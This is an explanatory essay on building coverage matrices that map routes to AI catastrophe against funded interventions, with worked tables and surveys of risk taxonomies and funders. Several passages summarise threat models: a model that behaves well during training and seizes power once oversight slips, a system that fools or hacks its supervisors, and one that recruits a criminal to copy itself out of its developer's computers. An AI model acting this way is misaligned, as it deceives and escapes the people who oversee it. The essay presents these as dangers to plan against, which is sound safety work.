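# Coverage matrices in AI safety planning: which interventions address which routes to catastrophe

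## What a coverage matrix is and why planners draw one

In AI safety planning, a coverage matrix is a table whose rows are ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe and whose columns are research programs, laws and other measures that might prevent it. Each cell records someone's judgment of whether, or how much, that measure helps against that danger. Software testers use similar tables to match requirements with tests, and network-security teams use them to match attack techniques with detection tools. People in all three fields draw these tables because a list of good projects, however long, doesn't show what the projects leave unprotected.

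### The argument from several routes

Suppose researchers learned how to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, which is roughly the aim of alignment research. Takeover by a system with its own goals would become much less likely, but someone who wanted to release an engineered virus would still have a capable and perhaps more obedient assistant. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, also suppose that the superpowers have agreed not to build destructive AI. They argue that one malevolent actor could still do massive harm, because stealing and spreading a powerful AI system might take little more than copying files.

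Blocking one path to catastrophe leaves the others open, and each path needs different tools. *Alignment is not all you need* contrasts misuse with misalignment. Governments can guard against misuse by extending what they already do to stop bioterrorists and by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack, whereas preventing misalignment may require researchers to quickly solve fundamental problems in machine learning, decision theory and philosophy. The two jobs overlap a little, since alignment might also reduce misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that refused harmful requests and that nobody could remove. How much credit a planner gives alignment research for reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic should therefore depend on how far they trust those safeguards.

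The argument is weaker if the paths are less separate than they look. Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic and political work, without a coup or sudden takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could concentrate this way, and that this route differs importantly from an AI-enabled coup, but doubts that the process would disempower everyone unless the AI systems were also misaligned. If the systems were aligned, the dozens of people in charge of the leading countries and companies would have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were heading for disaster, and it is unclear why they would carry on. If that is right, alignment research also protects against the worst version of gradual disempowerment. Other writers deny that alignment solves the problem. A planner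 can draw the table without settling this disagreement, but still has to put something in the cell for alignment research and gradual disempowerment.

The argument also fails, more simply, for someone who thinks 95% of the danger lies in one path. They have little use for a table and should probably just work on that path.

### Routes, interventions, cells and gaps

A route is a distinct causal path by which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. People in the field also use the terms "threat model", "hazard" and "failure mode", but these don't always refer to a whole path. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and a failure mode as a particular way a system might fail. Their list of eight hazards and failure modes includes deception by AI systems, which looks more like a step on the way to takeover than a separate catastrophe.

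An intervention is anything someone can fund or enact to lower the risk, such as a research agenda, a law, a company policy or a stockpile of protective equipment. The cell where a route's row crosses an intervention's column holds a coverage score, which may be a tick, a grade or an estimated percentage cut in the route's probability. A gap is a route whose row has few or low coverage scores.

Hendrycks and Mazeika came close to drawing such a table in 2022. For each of their eight hazards and failure modes, they described in prose which of twelve research directions could help. Laid out as a grid, their matches fill 25 of 96 cells. Two directions appear in four rows each: anomaly detection (spotting unusual events or model behavior) and cooperative AI (building systems that cooperate well with people and with one another). Three rows, including power-seeking by AI systems, have only two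 entries each. The grid would overstate what the research can do, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika match four directions to the use of AI as a weapon but warn that none of them decisively solves the problem, and they leave policy work outside their scope.

### What planners want it for

A coverage matrix can help planners find neglected routes. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the field's largest funder, wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outlook have no significant project behind them. It said the main reason was that funders rarely receive promising applications for such work. Its examples include policy advice in countries the field has neglected and better model specifications, which describe how an AI model should behave. It has since launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, saying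 that some critical, basic problems have no owner.

The funder mostly describes missing columns here. A missing column need not be a gap in the sense used above, because another intervention may already protect the same row. Every project on a funder's list may also be fully staffed while one route remains almost unblocked. A founder choosing between two ideas would want to know which rows each would fill, and whether other interventions already fill them.

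Planners can also use the table to check whether a set of grants is spread across routes. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, did something similar when it sorted its five grants from the first half of 2026 by which of two gaps they address. One gap is that regulators have the authority to test the most advanced models but lack the means to test for the right risks. To complete the exercise, a planner would set the grants against a full list of routes and see which rows stay empty.

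Spending totals by program are a poor substitute for a coverage matrix. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder is on track to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and has committed more than $150 million to biosecurity so far. Two of the largest grants it names are $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Both grants mainly address takeover by a misaligned system. The totals don't show how much of the billion addresses the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. *Extreme power concentration* offers the guess that policy work will do the most to counter that risk, in which case a portfolio of technical research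 could grow very large and hardly address it.

The remaining use is coordination between funders, for which demand is growing fastest. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders as of November 1, 2026, each expected to give between $4 million and $1 billion this year. The total is about $1.85 billion, but this counts some money twice because it passes through two funders. Their interests differ. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation looks for neglected work in Asia and Europe. The OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience covers biological and cyber defense, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people. With mandates like these, two funders can easily pay for the same cell, and all thirteen can leave a row empty because each assumes another will fund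 it.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a new public database of funding opportunities, complains that "every funder independently reconstructs the same map of the ecosystem". It expects billions of dollars from new donors, who will have to start from nothing. The database should help donors find out who needs money, but its profiles are organized by organization and project, so donors would still have to work out which routes to catastrophe the projects guard against.

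The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports a similar problem in research on how people could use AI in cyberattacks. After consulting researchers and funders in ten countries, the Forum found no shared map of what has funding and what does not. Funders told it that they coordinate ad hoc, each from its own theory of change (its account of how grants lead to results). Researchers described shifting their programs toward the priorities funders offered and away from the gaps they thought most serious. The Forum also recalls the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which ended a research fund that had committed some $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. No other funder was ready to take over the grantees. A shared table with the funders' names in the cells would at least have shown which rows depended on that one donor.

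A coverage matrix can include only what funders disclose. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but according to Manifund, it had not published the list by November 1.

### Two public requests

People outside the funding organizations have asked for this kind of table too. One user of an effective altruism forum asked whether anyone had systematically mapped the many new AI safety organizations to failure modes such as misalignment, misuse and gradual disempowerment. The user wanted to inform funding by seeing which threat models were well covered and where gaps remained. The user suggested combining an existing catalogue of AI risks with an existing list of organizations, but the post drew no comments.

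The other request came from a reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a very long annotated list of research agendas. The reader asked for a summary that would fit on one screen, perhaps a table with "the orthodox alignment problems as one axis". The review already contained most of the data, because the reviewers had noted under each agenda which problems it could help with, using a numbered list from a researcher who writes as Davidad. They listed three problems for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained model is computing: human values are hard to specify, a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors, and a confined system might smuggle itself out. They listed none for tests of what models can do, remarking that these are a barometer for risk.

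Someone could have turned those notes into a grid in an afternoon. It would have been narrower than the one the forum user wanted, because the review leaves out governance, policy and activism. Nearly all of the review's problems also concern AI systems that their makers fail to align or control, so an engineered pandemic, for example, would have had no row. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each agenda and called the matches their best guess.

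### A running example

The small table below makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has four routes and four interventions, and all its numbers are round figures invented for practice, not estimates.

Route A is takeover by misaligned AI (6% probability), route B is a pandemic engineered by people using AI (3%), route C is a seizure of power by a small group using AI (2%), and route D is a gradual loss of human influence (1%). The interventions are alignment research, biodefense, legal checks on power, and slowing the race between AI developers. In the first version, a tick means only that the intervention helps against the route.

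| Route | Alignment research | Biodefense | Legal checks on power | Slowing the race | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover by misaligned AI | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | 3 |
| B. Engineered pandemic | | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 |
| C. Seizure of power by a small group | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| D. Gradual loss of human influence | | | | ✓ | 1 |

Biodefense gets a tick against route A because a hostile AI system might itself use a pathogen, and good defenses would make that weapon ineffective. The cell for alignment research and route D is blank, a judgment that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to dispute. In this version of the matrix, slowing the race looks like the best option because it has a tick in every row, and D appears to be the route with the least coverage.

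The second version replaces each tick with the percentage by which the intervention cuts the route's probability.

| Route | Probability | Alignment research | Biodefense | Legal checks on power | Slowing the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Takeover by misaligned AI | 6% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| B. Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| C. Seizure of power by a small group | 2% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
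| D. Gradual loss of human influence | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The cuts are relative. Biodefense takes half of route B's 3%, which brings it down to 1.5%.

Ticks don't show the size of an effect. In row B, the tick for biodefense stands for a 50% cut and the tick for slowing the race stands for a 10% cut. Legal checks on power have only one tick in the table, but their 40% cut against route C is the second-largest effect in it, while slowing the race has no effect above 20% in any row.

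Counting ticks can even rank the rows wrongly. Route A has three ticks and route B has two, but B is better protected if each cut applies to whatever probability the other cuts have left. The three interventions against A then leave 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504 of its probability, while the two against B leave 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Ticks are easier to agree on than percentages. Two people can agree that biodefense helps against a pandemic without agreeing that it helps by 50%. A made-up percentage can also look more reliable than a well-founded tick.

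A planner dividing real money among interventions has to work in order. The planner first lists the rows, then adds the columns and scores the cells, and can then read the table for gaps. Next, the planner weights each route, since a gap in a 1% route may matter less than a half-covered 6% route. The planner then looks for causes that set off several routes at once and for conditions under which several defenses would fail together. The budget comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps.

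## Listing the routes to catastrophe

The running example has four rows to keep the table readable. A planner dividing real money needs a better reason for choosing the rows, and has to start by deciding what makes two routes different. Planners can easily skip this step and list whatever dangers come to mind.

### What separates one route from another

A planner could sort catastrophes by who or what causes the harm, by the means, by the technical fault behind it, or by how the world ends up. If an AI system with goals of its own released an engineered pathogen, each choice would put that event in a different row, grouped with different catastrophes.

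| What divides the rows | Row for this event | A neighbor in the same row |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | Harm caused by AI systems | A hostile system shuts down power grids |
| The means used | Biological attack | Terrorists release a virus they designed with AI help |
| The technical fault | Training gave the system the wrong goal | A system with the same fault takes over an army |
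| The end state | Extinction, or rule by AI if some people survive | Anything else that kills everyone |

The best way to divide the routes depends on which interventions the planner can fund or carry out. Vaccines and air filters work no matter who released the pathogen, so a biodefense funder would probably divide by means. A company that trains AI systems can't build hospitals, but it can treat a hostile user differently from a hostile model, so it has reason to divide by who causes the harm. Dividing by technical fault suits alignment researchers but hardly anyone else, because an outbreak caused by an AI would look the same whatever had gone wrong in training. End states help planners judge how bad a route is, but they make poor rows because nearly every intervention acts long before the end.

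Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), sorts dangers by who causes the harm, so that each group calls for similar countermeasures. It separates misuse from misalignment because defenses against bad people differ a lot from defenses against bad AI systems.

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that as AI systems start to act on their own, misusing one will mean giving it an instruction, after which it will behave much like a system that had the idea itself. The technical work is similar too, since finding a backdoor planted in a model is a lot like finding out whether the model is waiting for a chance to change its behavior. Ngo would instead speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately,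 and sort them by size, from small groups such as terrorists up to states.

I think the most useful part of the talk for a table-maker is its bioweapons example.

 

A single row for engineered pandemics may cover two routes, attacks by terrorists and attacks by states. People usually picture terrorists, and openly released models might well help them. But militaries have built most of the worst bioweapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so against a state, open models may mainly help the defenders. If Ngo is right about this, the same policy on open models helps against one route and hurts against the other, and the planner should split the row.

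Ngo is partly right on the larger question. Shah and colleagues' plan uses monitoring and access controls against both misuse and misalignment, which is the overlap Ngo describes. But the effect of other interventions depends on who is in charge. For example, a prison sentence might deter a human conspirator but would do little to deter a model.

Sorting risks by who causes the harm also leaves some that fit neither category. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) took risks from existing frameworks and recorded whether a human or an AI system caused each one. Of the risks they could code, 21% fit neither label, because the harm arose from people and AI interacting or because the source didn't make the cause clear.

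The running example defines its routes by different principles. Routes A and C concern who ends up in charge, B concerns a weapon, and D concerns a slow process. The hostile system's pathogen belongs in row A only because row B is limited to pandemics engineered "by people using AI". A mixed list can work if the wording of the rows makes clear where cases like this one belong.

### Five published lists

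The longest list comes from the AI Risk Repository, a database at MIT. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. They started from an earlier taxonomy of risks from language models and added categories for risks it didn't cover, such as competition between AI developers. All four routes in the running example have rough counterparts in the repository: AI pursuing its own goals (A), cyberattacks and weapons (B), power centralization (C), and loss of human agency (D).

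Many of the other twenty would be odd choices for rows. Governance failure, competitive dynamics and lack of transparency can make several routes more likely, but none of them is a path to catastrophe on its own. Exposure to toxic content is a much smaller harm than a takeover. Experts in a 2026 survey did give all 24 some chance of catastrophe, but $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe under the survey's definition. The repository catalogs AI risks of every size, so a planner has to pick out the routes to catastrophe.

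Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), which the 2024 review of research agendas used for its notes, pairs each of thirteen problems with a proposed solution. For example, goals learned in training may go wrong in new situations, a superintelligence could hack the software supervising it, and someone else may deploy an unsafe system first. The problems are obstacles to safety, and most concern the same route to catastrophe, takeover by a misaligned system. Some are obstacles to a particular remedy. The tenth, for instance, is that humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe, which matters mainly for plans to build such minds.

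Obstacles differ from routes as entries in a table. Blocking one route removes its share of the danger even if the others stay open, but overcoming one obstacle may not reduce the danger at all, because the system can still escape control through the next. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the research agendas that address each of the thirteen obstacles, and a low count needn't mean that any route is open.

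Davidad's list has no separate entry for misuse. A reply in the discussion below it places misuse of superintelligence under the eleventh problem, someone else deploying first. Another reply says that society has to deal with misuse sooner than with accidents, because catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology.

In its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's safety team took ten existing accounts of how misaligned AI could end in catastrophe and classified each by technical cause and path. The causes are specification gaming, in which a system exploits flaws in the objective its trainers set, and goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that fits the training data but goes wrong in other situations. Three accounts involve only specification gaming, two involve only goal misgeneralization, and five involve both. Eight accounts reach catastrophe through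 a misaligned system seeking power, and the other two through many systems interacting badly.

Grouping the same ten stories by cause gives three rows, and grouping them by path gives two. The review was meant to help choose alignment research projects, for which causes matter. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* later called the classification inadequate because some of the causes needed finer distinctions. Neither the original list of causes nor a finer one would help a government decide whether to fund vaccines.

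DeepMind's 2025 plan has a wider scope and divides risks into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it will, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or systems, where changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment wouldn't have prevented the harm.

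Shah and colleagues then set aside two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. This second reason makes sense for DeepMind but not for a foundation or a parliament, which may find new institutions the most natural thing to fund. Anyone who uses the two remaining areas as rows therefore also adopts a company's view of what it can do.

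The last list, from Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), includes a worked path to catastrophe for each of six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offense; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Chin chose the first three because leading AI companies already test for the relevant capabilities, and the others because they differ in kind, for example in whether anyone intends the harm or how many systems cause it.

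For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent system, the event is that it builds bioweapons and drones, and the consequence is extinction. Bioweapons appear in two of the six rows, but this is not a problem here because the rows differ in who makes the weapon.

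### When two rows hold the same event

Overlap does more damage when the wording doesn't make clear where an event belongs. The MIT list has separate entries for "dangerous capabilities" and for "weapons and cyberattacks". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the list for an expert survey, explains the difference in a footnote. The weapons entry covers people deliberately using AI as a tool. The capabilities entry covers dangers from the abilities themselves, whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or accident. The paper adds that an AI helping someone synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

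Slattery and colleagues dealt with this in the repository by coding each risk under the single most relevant entry. That works for a catalog, but in a coverage matrix, a planner who kept both rows would probably tick biodefense twice for stopping the same pandemic. Keeping both rows could also inflate the total probability. The four routes in the running example add up to 12%, and entering the 3% for an engineered pandemic in a second row would raise the total to 15% even though the danger hadn't changed.

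Chin's scheme suggests a repair. A dangerous capability is a hazard, the first link in several chains, so the planner can move it from the list of rows to the description of each route that starts from it. Where two real routes still overlap, the planner needs a tie-break rule, such as filing every attack under whoever decided to carry it out. Shah and colleagues describe a case that would test this rule, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment and would mostly apply the defenses for both. A table still needs to list the case in one row, and the rule would put it under misalignment because the system made the plan.

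### Splitting and merging rows

Rows should also be about equally detailed. The MIT list has three entries for discrimination and toxic content but only one for malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the weapons entry covers everything from national weapons programs to lone actors with off-the-shelf tools. They kept it whole because finer divisions would have overburdened their experts, who already had to rate 24 risks in several ways. Adding rows also makes more work for a planner, who must score each new row in every column.

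Listing some routes in more detail than others matters because people count rows. In the running example, only slowing the race has a tick against route D, the gradual loss of human influence. If D is split into loss of economic, political and cultural influence, each new row gets that one tick. If a row with fewer than two ticks counts as neglected, the split turns one neglected row into three.

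| Version of the list | Rows | Neglected rows | Share neglected | Probability in neglected rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 25% | 1% |
| D split into three | 6 | 3 | 50% | 1% |
| A split into three | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1% |
| C and D merged | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The split raises the share of routes that look neglected from a quarter to half, even though the same projects are running and the neglected rows still account for 1% of the probability in total. Someone raising money for work on gradual disempowerment could produce the second line of the table without stating anything false, and someone who wanted to play the problem down could instead split route A by technical fault, give each part A's three ticks, and report that only 17% of routes are neglected.

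Merging is worse because it hides a gap. A merged row for C and D, called something like "people lose power", gets ticks for both legal checks and slowing the race, so it looks reasonably well covered even though the legal checks do nothing about D.

Using percentages in the cells helps only partly. Legal checks cut C by 40%, or 0.8 of the merged row's 3 percentage points, so their merged cell should be about 27%. Slowing the race cuts each route by 0.2 points, so its merged cell should be about 13%. Applying both cuts to the merged row leaves 1.91%, while calculating the two routes separately leaves 1.88%. The error in the total is small, but the merged table still doesn't show the gap at D.

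A sensible rule is to split a row when at least one column would have different scores for its parts, and to merge two rows when every column has the same score for both. By this rule, D should stay a single row for now. Splitting it into three would be justified if the planner later added a column for election law, which might protect political influence but do little for wages.

### A story for each row

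Two planners may both write "takeover by misaligned AI" when one is thinking of a sudden coup and the other of a slow one in which companies hand over decisions to AI for years. They may then score the same cell very differently. Writing a story of about a paragraph for each row, instead of only a short label, reveals such disagreements early.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah asks that a threat model include a development model, which explains how people come to build the dangerous system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra's account, one of the ten in the 2022 review, has both. Companies race to build powerful models, training on human feedback is enough to make them very capable, and the companies take only basic precautions. One model works out that it is in training, behaves well while humans are in control,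 and seizes power when their control slips. A planner can see from this account where the interventions in the columns would act. Slowing the race changes the first assumption, and alignment research might change the goals the model learns.

Vaguer stories are harder to use. Joseph Carlsmith, whose argument is also in the review, divides the case for catastrophe into six claims and multiplies their probabilities to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers thought the breakdown helped with estimating probabilities and locating disagreements, but found it hard to draw concrete research questions from it.

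A good story can also reveal cells that a label would miss. Most of Chin's countermeasures to sudden loss of control act early in the chain, such as halting development before systems can automate too much AI research. But in Chin's story the system kills people partly with bioweapons, so biodefense, which already has a score against route A in the running example, might interrupt the chain at a late stage.

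That score is only 10% because the story is one way the route could unfold, and many takeovers might not need a pathogen. Adding detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though it always makes the story less likely. Chin warns that each pathway shows a single scenario and doesn't cover a significant share of the ways the risk could unfold. The planner should use the story to understand the row and then score the whole row.

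### Routes that a borrowed list leaves out

Copying an existing list saves weeks but usually leaves out some routes. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered 8 of their 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. Only 7% of frameworks mentioned risks from AI systems interacting with one another, though two of the ten stories in the 2022 review end with such interactions.

Official lists also omit some routes. According to Chin, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names CBRN weapons, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation as its systemic risks. A planner who used these as rows would have a place for routes A and B, and route D might fit under loss of control. Route C, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, would have no row, so the table wouldn't show a gap there even if nobody was working to prevent it.

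DeepMind's four areas omit part of route C, though less obviously. Suppose the heads of an AI company use their own obedient system to take over a country. The takeover isn't misuse or misalignment as the plan defines them, because both require harm against the developer's intent. The system knows what it is doing, so it isn't a mistake. If the plot would have stopped had one executive changed their mind, it isn't structural either. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", but that warning is easily lost when someone copies the four headings into a spreadsheet.

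Comparing two or three lists from different kinds of organization will catch many of these omissions. For the rest, the table needs a row called "other or unknown". Most of its cells will stay blank, since nobody can say whether a vaccine program helps against a danger that no one has described. Slowing the race might get a modest score, because extra time helps people notice new dangers. When planners have put several similar scenarios in that row, they should give those scenarios a separate row.

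## Listing the interventions and scoring the cells

A planner can describe the routes to catastrophe in ten or twenty paragraphs, but people have proposed hundreds of measures against AI risk, and many overlap or go by several names. The planner has to reduce these measures to perhaps a dozen columns, then decide what an entry in a cell will mean.

### Choosing the columns

The MIT group behind the AI Risk Repository has also catalogued mitigations, meaning actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 of these from 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including the US government's risk profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and California's failed safety bill, SB 1047. They sorted all but 16 into four categories with 23 subcategories. The 16 unsorted mitigations included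 "avoiding hype" and "safety culture".

| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |

These counts reflect what the documents cover, which is a poor guide to what matters. Two long government documents, one American and one British, supply 373 of the 831 mitigations. Model alignment accounts for only nine, from five documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier draft of the same work, highlights that low number because alignment is so basic to preventing catastrophe.

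The subcategories also need changes before they can serve as columns. The MIT group tried several ways of grouping mitigations, including by the risk they address and by who carries them out. It chose to combine the stage of an AI system's life with whether the measure acts on the model or on people, because that combination fit the most mitigations. This makes sense for a catalog, but it puts a hazard-analysis method from engineering and the checks a company makes before buying an AI system together under "risk management". Nobody could say how much that column reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic. As with rows, a planner should split this column because its parts would get different scores.

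Most of the 13 documents are about what AI developers should do. Of the interventions in the running example, alignment research has its own subcategory but biodefense does not. A planner who copied the 23 headings would have nowhere to put vaccines or air filters, and in the row for engineered pandemics, protection would seem to depend entirely on AI companies' safeguards.

### When an intervention acts

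Sorting the columns by when each intervention takes effect is a quick way to see whether a plan relies on prevention. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of protection: prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities: that a catastrophe starts, that it becomes global if it starts, and that it kills everyone if it becomes global. Halving any one of these halves the probability of extinction, so response and resilience are worth considering even when prevention seems more natural.

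Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, begin at a later point. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread as AI gets cheaper to develop, whatever the first developers do, and ask how society could cope. It can avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them so that an attempt does no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. Applied to an engineered pandemic, the two schemes sort measures roughly like this:

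| Measure | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Bernardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse to help | Prevention | Outside the scheme, since it changes the AI |
| Prison sentences for attackers | Prevention | Avoid |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Prevention | Defend |
| Vaccines developed during the outbreak | Response | Remedy |
| Refuges with food and equipment | Resilience | Remedy |

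The first scheme is better for checking the balance between early and late measures. The second suits a government with no AI companies of its own, because it divides up the measures such a government could still take. Neither fits every route. A gradual loss of human influence has no clear starting point, so a planner would struggle to say which measures prevent it and which respond to it.

The "biodefense" column is also broad. DNA screening might stop a terrorist but do nothing about a state with its own laboratories, while a vaccine could help against both. A planner who has split the pandemic row between terrorists and states probably needs to split the biodefense column too.

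### Five meanings of a score

Consider the cell where alignment research meets route A, takeover by misaligned AI. What belongs there depends on the question the planner is asking.

| Question | Answer for this cell |
|---|---|
| Does the text of the agenda, law or policy mention the risk? | Yes, in many agendas |
| Is work under way? | Yes, a great deal |
| Would the work help if it succeeded? | Yes, enormously |
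| Do experts believe it helps? | Many do, but they disagree about how much |
| Has anyone measured the effect? | Not on takeovers, since none has happened |

People use "coverage" for all of these questions. The first is the easiest to check, but not every document gives a planner the information needed. Of the 13 documents in the MIT inventory, seven explicitly link their mitigations to risks, two only imply a link, and four give none. Answers to the last question are the most convincing, but researchers can usually measure only a proxy for catastrophe, such as how often a model can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions.

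The percentages in the running example are estimates of a sixth quantity, which combines the second and third. It is the expected reduction in risk, allowing for the chance that the work fails. If successful alignment research would remove 90% of the danger in route A and has a one-in-three chance of success, its score is 30%. Someone who enters 90% in the same cell may have the same beliefs but be estimating the reduction if the research succeeds.

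Tables can't be merged if their ticks mean different things. Suppose a funder ticks cells where projects are running, and a think tank ticks cells where work would help if it succeeded. In the cell for slowing the race and route D, the gradual loss of human influence, the funder leaves a blank because it knows of no projects, while the think tank enters a tick. If someone combines the tables and keeps every tick, the route looks covered although nobody is doing the work. Keeping only the ticks that appear in both tables avoids this mistake, but then a blank may mean either that useful work has no money, which is a reason to fund it, or that the work would be useless, which is a reason not to.

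Keeping both tables and comparing them is better. A cell ticked in the think tank's table but blank in the funder's is a possible grant. The reverse is also worth finding, because it marks an active project that wouldn't help even if it succeeded.

### Ticks, grades and percentages

Ordered grades, such as none, low, medium and high, are a compromise between ticks and percentages. They record that one effect is bigger than another without anyone having to choose between 35% and 40%. Many tables use numbers for the grades, including one rubric that scores policies from 0 to 3, and people then average them.

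Averaging the grades can mislead because the steps between them may differ in size. Suppose a planner grades the running example with 0 for no effect, 1 for a cut of up to 15%, 2 for a cut between 15% and 35%, and 3 for anything larger.

| Intervention | A | B | C | D | Average grade | Average cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Biodefense | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 15% |
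| Legal checks on power | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Slowing the race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 15% |

By average grade, slowing the race is well ahead of biodefense, yet the cuts behind the grades have the same average. If biodefense cut route B by 90% instead of 50%, its average cut would rise to 25%, while its average grade would stay at 1.0. (Averaging the cuts has a fault of its own, since it treats a 1% route and a 6% route as equally important.)

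Averaging several people's grades for one cell causes a similar problem. If half the scorers think an intervention is worthless and the other half think it has a large effect, the average is 1.5, a grade that none of them gave. Reporting how many people chose each grade would preserve the disagreement.

Percentages can be averaged more sensibly, but each needs a stated baseline. "Alignment research cuts route A by 30%" could refer to the research already funded or to ten times as much, with or without the other interventions. Two careful scorers who choose different baselines will give different scores even if they agree about the research's effects.

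### What 76 experts thought of 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is the largest attempt among the 13 documents in the MIT inventory to fill in a table like this from expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts on how well 27 measures would work against four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and a category combining CBRN risks with other serious threats to public health and safety.

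Of the 303 people invited, 76 gave complete answers. Experts in AI safety were the largest group, at 38%. About 16%, or 12 people, specialized in CBRN risks and AI. Only 8% worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. The experts rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible". Then they each picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

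Eight measures ranked highest. Each range below shows the lowest and highest shares of experts in agreement across the risks.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
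| External assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Intolerable risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Filtering of model inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits among their ten choices. Few doubted that the measures were feasible. Only 9% marked checking customers' identities before giving them access to risky models as not feasible, and that was the highest share for any measure.

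These percentages measure how many experts agree, so they can't serve as cuts in probability in the running example. Even if 91% of experts agree that incident reporting helps, they might all think it removes only a tenth of the risk. A measure with 51% support could have divided the experts because it would either work extremely well or fail.

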